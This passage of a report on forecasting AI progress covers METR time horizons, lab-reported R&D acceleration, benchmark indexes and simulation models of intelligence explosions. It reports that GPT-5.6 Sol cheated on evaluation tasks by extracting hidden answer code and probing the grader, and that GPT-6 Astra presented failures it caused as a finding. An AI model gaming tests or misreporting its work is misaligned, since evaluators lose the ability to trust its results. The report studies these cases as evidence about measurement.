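METR began repeating the trial with better tools in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that losing these developers probably made AI look less useful than it was. Lower pay also changed who took part, and the time spent on a task became hard to measure when developers ran several AI agents at once.

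METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot with a different design, in which every participant was randomly assigned an AI model. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the eight-hour results of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours of active work, a speed-up of 1.8. This is the speed-up from using a newer model instead of an older one, so it can't be compared directly with Kwa's 2.5. It also comes from a single task with an easily measured goal. But METR could repeat the study with each new model, which would give forecasters a trend that doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own work.

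### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind report

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% figure drew the most attention, and Campbell (2026) used it in the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends on what those models classified as leading.

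In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

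In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind sounded less cautious. In an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. AI could have taken over work from people without raising the overall pace of progress, or the pace could have changed during the autumn. Outsiders have no data to show which explanation is right.

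These figures also cannot be used to rank the two companies, because Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work, DeepMind's 88% is a share of code changes, and the companies apply different standards for human involvement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training, staffing and the scores of unreleased models, but did not try out those models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

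The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimated speed-up also depends on how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is assumed to vary. Other assumptions gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

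Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

METR also asked what had caused the acceleration, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though Anthropic's staff did not agree among themselves on a figure.

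Tadepalli objects that this leaves out research compute, which is used for experiments rather than final training runs. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test them. In Greenblatt's formula, when labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the speed-up. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half. However, he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and one could also credit some of its effect to AI, since AI made the purchase worthwhile. Regular figures on how Anthropic divides its compute would help settle this.

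*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if METR's central estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and compute is still growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and research compute, labour has to be about nine times as productive. Cotra's range is 4 to 9, and she suggests the current figure may be around 10, because good ideas get harder to find.

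Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12x in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. That is far above Kwa's July estimate of 2.5x, even allowing for his figure being a few months older and covering only help with coding. Either AI became much more useful over the summer, or research compute explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks, or the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

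Readers can't check which, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Initial conditions that only companies can see

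When the asteroid 2024 YR4 seemed to threaten the Earth, NASA and ESA could each calculate the risk from observations of it. AI forecasters often have to start from measurements that a company has chosen to release, and those arrive late. Developers use their newest models internally before the public hears of them, and never release some. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and then returned to its old rate. Including the internal models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

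Companies can also describe the same evidence differently in public and in private. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

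A difference this small matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and Cotra thought in November that the company had already met the one for dramatic acceleration. Whether it has met that threshold depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7, but if it accounts for less than half, the figure is below 1.45. So even people who have seen internal data can be unsure whether a numerically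 defined milestone has happened.

The uncertainty is larger for forecasts of later milestones. Suppose a milestone is six years away at Anthropic's old pace. It would take 4.6 years at 1.3 times that pace, three years at twice the pace, and two years at three times the pace. METR said none of these speeds would surprise it. The calculation also assumes that the pace stays constant, but METR found no bottleneck that would stop it from rising further. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, brought its dates forward mainly because of METR's assessment.

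Anthropic says it will let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to what its own risk teams have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported the idea. That would make one company's figures more trustworthy. To compare companies, evaluators would also need them to use the same benchmarks, starting date and definition of AI-led work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind currently share none of these.

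## Trends in what released models can do

Anyone can test a released model. If the results follow a regular pattern from one release to the next, a forecaster can extend the pattern without measuring the inputs. Most benchmarks are poorly suited to this because they often saturate within a few years, or even months. METR's time horizon has no upper limit, so it is one of the few measures with a trend long enough to extrapolate.

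### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps in calculating a model's time horizon:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can grade.
2. It hires professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
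3. Each AI model attempts every task six times, with tools and a generous limit on its output. Staff check the runs for cheating.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The length at which this curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The fitted curve is logistic, which means it falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

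ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7, a model would succeed on about 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR finds the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of models' horizons against their release dates, using only models that set a record at release. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and o3's was nearly two hours. That is almost 12 doublings in the six years between their releases.

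A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for two hours, because the people METR times are new to each task, and someone who knew the project well would finish sooner.

The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result, whereas a fitted curve would predict about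 60% if attempts were independent. Something other than length evidently strongly affects whether a model can do a task.

### Why the doubling time has fallen

In March 2025 METR put the doubling time of models' time horizon at about seven months. In January 2026 it reported 4.3 months for models released since 2023, and by November the figure was about 3.6 months. At these rates the horizon grows about 3.3-fold, 7-fold and 10-fold a year. METR had also changed its tasks and the period it measured, so the shorter doubling times may not mean that progress sped up twice.

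METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January update, makes it possible to separate these effects. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228, and then calculated the doubling time with both sets:

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

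(METR did not retest the earliest models, so both figures in the top row use the original estimates for them.)

With the original tasks, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 165 when the fit leaves out models from before 2023. Switching to the revised tasks cuts it to 131 days, for nearly the same models over the same years. So about half of the total drop comes from using a more recent period, and half from changing the tasks. The revised tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the trend even though the models hadn't changed. METR considers the new set an improvement but accepts that it measures something slightly different.

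For its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR changed the tasks again, adding much longer and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the new doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is within January's 95% range of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023, and longer than January's estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. There is good evidence that the horizon has grown faster since 2023 than its old rate of doubling every seven months, but the November figure is not evidence of a further speed-up during 2026.

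### From 12 hours to a month of work

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach 167 hours, which is a month of work (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year). The horizon has to double this many times:

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

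Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

| Doubling time | Wait from February 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 27 months | May 2028 |
| 4.3 months | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 14 months | April 2027 |

The starting point is as uncertain as the rate. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. If the doubling time is 4.3 months, the wait is 6 months starting from 66 hours and 21 months starting from 5.3 hours. Astronomers narrowed the possible orbits of the asteroid 2024 YR4 by observing it again. METR needs more long tasks to narrow its range, because running Opus 4.6 on the same tasks again would help little.

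By November, METR had estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a 40-hour working week, according to Faisal. The model was available by October, eight months after Opus 4.6, when the three rates imply horizons of about 26, 44 and 56 hours. The estimate is closest to the path with a doubling time of 4.3 months, but we can't use it to choose between the paths. The highest of the three figures is only about twice the lowest, while the top of the range for Opus 4.6 alone is 12 times the bottom, and METR measured the two models on different tasks. The two faster paths would take more than four years to differ by a factor of five.

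Cotra's forecasts show how much a noisy starting point can matter. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours after the Opus 4.6 result, and after AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler that would take people weeks or months. The November measurement fell between the two forecasts.

### Running out of long tasks

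To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. It had few such tasks for Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its results on a few others determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%, and the crossing point may lie beyond any task in the set. The longest of the 228 tasks took about 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

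Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the top of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to time, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and used estimates for the others.

GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another weakness. METR caught this OpenAI model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the grading program would check. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

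| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 20 months of progress. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement was reasonable, but because it relied partly on the trend, the result cannot be used to test the trend.

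The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks as having no valid measured time, usually because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. An error the size of the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

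The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons because an error that affects every task by the same factor doesn't change the trend. If all the recorded times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, its recorded times for those tasks would be too short. The newest models' horizons would then be too low and the measured doubling time too long. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

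Even with perfect timing, it would be unclear what a longer horizon means. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. It was therefore much easier for developers to raise the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours. If it does, a small improvement in AI could raise the horizon from a week to several months, whereas a steep rise in difficulty could keep the horizon from growing even as models improved.

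### Work that a program cannot grade

METR's original tasks all have answers that a program can check. Developers can train models by reinforcement learning much more easily on such tasks than on work where success is slow or hard to judge, so a trend in checkable tasks may overstate progress on other work.

The November update included tests of judgement, and the models did badly on them. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

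Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried to automate its own office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

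A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the missing 35% may be the hardest part. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work. When a model does meet the whole standard, the change can be abrupt. Epoch dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none of the six met the standard.

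Whether judgement is falling further behind software matters more to a forecaster than the current size of the gap. METR found similar exponential trends in several kinds of work, at very different levels. Suppose the horizon on judgement tasks is a hundredth of the horizon on software tasks. If it also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach today's software level in about two years. If it doubles every seven months, it will take nearly four years, and software will be much further ahead by then. METR's and Epoch's tests of judgement are too new to show which is happening.

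The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is growing. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared projections of METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October.

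His point about messy work agrees with METR's and Epoch's results, but the ratios are hard to interpret. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. The model described earlier has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If 15% of its tasks were bound to fail whatever their length, its 80% horizon would drop to about 8 minutes without any change in the model. If 20% were bound to fail, it would have no 80% horizon. Four months is also a short period for measuring a growth rate.

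A time horizon may not be worth calculating in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite work on video understanding, and on a broad range of economically useful tasks, in which the time a person needs to complete a task is a poor predictor of whether an AI model will succeed at it.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Another way round saturation is to replace each worn-out benchmark with a harder one and link them all together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 38 benchmarks and 179 models, using 1,324 scores. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b depends on three numbers:

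score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model with a capability of 2 scores 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.5, and 27% on one with a difficulty of 2.5.

The links come from models that took several of the same tests. If an old model took an easy and a medium test, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links both models and all three tests. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the table of scores. Only the difference C − D affects a score, so the scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

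The method uses no dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

A forecaster using these scores in early September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, could easily have predicted too little progress. A line through GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later with a score of 1.81, reaches only 2.0 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. That error is more than a year of progress at the usual rate. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adding 0.55 units a year gives about 2.4, which is much closer, but Ho and colleagues estimated that rate partly from reasoning models that the forecaster had not seen.

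A capability of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues also fitted a conversion to METR's measure:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, between METR's original estimate of 2.3 hours and its revised one of 3.6. Extending the trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 34 hours for October 2026, or 22 to 59 hours across the range of growth rates. METR's figure of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra is well inside that range, though METR used different tasks by then. The further the extrapolation goes, the more the exponential magnifies small errors in C. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues project a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

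Epoch AI keeps a rescaled version up to date as the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. A single number hides differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. Someone using the overall index to forecast a software milestone would therefore be following the wrong model. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, because few models do well enough on them to show how hard they are. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate that difficulty.

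### Which curve to extend

Progress that looks linear on the capability index looks exponential when measured as a time horizon, because the time horizon rises exponentially with the index. Forecasters who argue over whether AI is "improving exponentially" are therefore partly arguing about units. Even after choosing a unit, they still have to choose a curve, and the dates they predict depend on that choice.

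METR chose an exponential because it fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and better than a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a definite date. It did not use an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown, and small changes in the data would then give wildly different ceilings. The reason is in the formula:

h(t) = H / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

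In a logistic curve, H is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which the curve is halfway to it, and k sets the speed. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly the exponential H × e^(k(t − t₀)). If we double H and move t₀ later by one doubling time, the early part of the curve barely changes, so early data contain almost no information about the ceiling.

Suppose the true ceiling is 100 hours. When a pure exponential reaches 10 hours, the S-shaped curve is at 9.1, a difference far too small for METR to detect. When the exponential reaches 100 hours, the S-shaped curve is at 50, and a forecaster could still miss the slowdown because horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

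Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on 15 leading models and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. As they partly acknowledge, that comparison favours their curve, because they chose it to minimise this error, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. When errors are squared in minutes, a 15-minute error counts the same for GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes as for a three-hour horizon, so the newest models have the most influence on the fit.

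The forecast failed eleven days after the date on the paper, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. An S-shaped curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint, which the forecast put around June 2025. METR's original estimates for models released around then were between one and a half and two hours, so the curve should level off at three to four hours. The low end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours.

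Ge and colleagues offered the curve to show how fragile the exponential was, not as a firm forecast, and they agreed that data alone could not rule out an exponential. They also proposed that a model's ability is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of several such curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one flattens, if each starts to level off as the next takes over. On this view, the trend has continued because new breakthroughs kept coming, and it will end when they stop. Their fit put the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026, and METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

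The choice of curve matters little for a near milestone and a great deal for a distant one. The next table starts from 12 hours with a doubling time of 4.3 months, and compares a constant rate with rates at which each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before:

| Target horizon | Each doubling 10% quicker | Constant | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 14 months | 16 months | 19 months |
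| 2,000 hours (a work-year) | 23 months | 32 months | 44 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten work-years) | 29 months | 46 months | 76 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 43 months. Cotra gives a reason why something like this could happen. People routinely break a year-long project into pieces that take a few weeks, though they can't usefully split an hour of debugging between several programmers. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, and other agents could divide up the work and keep track of it, they might make steady progress on projects of any length. She doubts this would fully work, because people on a large project rely on an understanding of the whole that their written plans don't capture.

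Forecasters therefore have to consider what drives the trend as well as extrapolate the fitted curve. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the total. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is evidence against such a slowdown.

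AI progress could follow different curves at different times. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how growth might change if AI takes over AI research. While people do the research, ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI does more of it, each generation of models arrives sooner and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once developers can't shorten the generations any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much quicker pace, and finally flattens as ability approaches its limit. A forecaster who extended a curve fitted to one phase would get the next phase wrong.

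## Simulation models that turn trends into dates

Some researchers forecast through changes of pace like these by calculating the rate of progress at each step instead of extending a single curve. They write equations for how compute, algorithms and research effort affect one another, choose starting values, and run the calculation forward until it reaches a milestone. Clairaut did much the same for Halley's comet, but he had Newton's law and measured positions, while AI modellers have to choose their own equations and guess many of the numbers in them. Most therefore run the calculation thousands of times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a plausible range, and report the median date, by which half of the runs have reached the milestone.

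### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" set the pattern for later models. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and then when developers would have that much.

Nobody had trained such a system, so she estimated the compute needed by comparison with biology. Several of her estimates, or anchors, start from the human brain's computing capacity and differ in how far ahead the AI must plan. The highest anchor is 10⁴⁵ operations, roughly what all animal brains have performed over evolutionary history. She weighted the anchors by plausibility and averaged them.

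The compute available depends on spending, the price of computing and algorithmic progress. If their combined growth is steady, the wait is

years = log(compute needed / compute available now) / log(yearly growth factor)

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If the milestone needs 10³⁵ operations and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, about the rate Cotra expected, it would be reached 22 years after GPT-3. Her full calculation, which also gave weight to higher compute requirements, had a median date of about 2050.

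Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was flawed. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected AI to come from a new approach that nobody could model as a steady gain in efficiency, much as people could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900. He also argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the forecast date should be earlier.

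Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares Cotra's inputs with what happened. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she projected. She was close on spending and on the price of computing, though she left out the growing length of training runs. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when efficiency was tripling every year.

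Cotra relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a given result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for her milestone because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a benchmark. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

In the simplified example, correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone shortens the wait from 22 years to 13, and also correcting the estimate of compute growth shortens it to 12. John Crox, who checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data in 2025, found that the corrected inputs moved the model's date from 2043 to 2030.

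Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's approach was mostly sound and that one bad estimate made its answer wrong. It also says that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has appeared, although he was right to expect an earlier date. But the review judges the corrected date of 2030 partly by how well it matches current opinion. Researchers can measure how fast compute has grown, but not whether the milestone needs 10³⁰ or 10⁴⁰ operations. At the actual rate of growth, that difference changes the date by about ten years.

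Some critics had noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two numbers, and pointed out that Cotra had done little research on algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said she had used single values for important inputs that should have been ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now expect.

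### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) tries to derive the compute requirement from a scaling law instead of biology. It assumes that a model can do much of an expert's work if it can write a scientific paper that a judge can't tell from the expert's.

A model's avoidable loss is the average amount of evidence that each token gives a perfect judge that the model, not a person, wrote the text. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs ln 10, or about 2.3, units of evidence. Epoch AI's central guess is that a human judge needs 53 times as many tokens as a perfect one. A human judge would then learn as much from a 5,600-token paper as a perfect judge would from 106 tokens. To pass, the model needs an avoidable loss below 2.3 / 106, or about 0.022.

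Chinchilla's avoidable loss is about 0.16. With Besiroglu's constants, reducing it to 0.022 would take about 60,000 times Chinchilla's compute, or 3 × 10²⁸ operations. No scaling experiment has tested the formula over such a wide range of compute.

Epoch AI used ranges for all these numbers and projected the available compute much as Cotra had. The median date was 2029, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. The range is so wide partly because nobody had measured how well people can spot machine-written research. Epoch AI polled its own staff to get the 53 and the length of text a model would have to write undetected. The 80% range for that length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Epoch AI also treated the compute requirement as a rough upper limit, since AI might transform research without imitating human papers so closely.

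### When AI does the research

Both models treat algorithmic progress as an external trend. If AI does more of the research, the rate of progress depends on how good AI already is, so a simulation has to include this feedback.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the feedback with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the pair will also need two months, and progress will continue at the same pace. Progress slows down if the doubling takes more papers than that (six would take them three months) and speeds up if it takes fewer (three would take them a month and a half).

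The general equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^m

A is the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. R is research effort. The exponent b sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and m sets how much extra effort helps. If researchers duplicate each other's work, m is below 1.

Once AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

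dA/dt ∝ A^(1+m−b)

Dividing by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(m−b). Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(m−b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b−m) times as long as the last. With r = m/b, this becomes

next doubling time / last doubling time = 2^(b(1−r))

If r is above 1, every doubling is quicker than the one before. If r is below 1, every doubling is slower. The table takes b = 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes one month:

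| r | Each doubling time compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 30 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 months |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 2 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. When r is 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 months. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Nobody knows how far away that limit is, but r has to fall as the software approaches it.

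r determines whether progress speeds up, but the pace also depends on b. Forethought sets m to 1 and lets b vary, so for r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, rather than 23% longer. Even so, if the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold within a year before slowing further.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that software will eventually grow r times as fast. For algorithms in general, the typical efficiency gain has been 28% a year, while the number of computer scientists and programmers in the United States has grown by about 7% a year, so r is roughly 4. Forethought treats that figure with caution and gives more weight to Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields:

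| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

The image recognition estimate is the most relevant to current AI. Its 90% range, 0.8 to 2.4, includes both slowing and accelerating progress. Forethought raises its estimate to between 1 and 4 because these studies leave out gains from later stages of training and from new abilities.

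The main objection is that all these figures come from years when computing power was also growing. More chips let researchers run more experiments. If the number of chips stopped growing, extra AI researchers might have to queue to test their ideas. Forethought therefore lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2.

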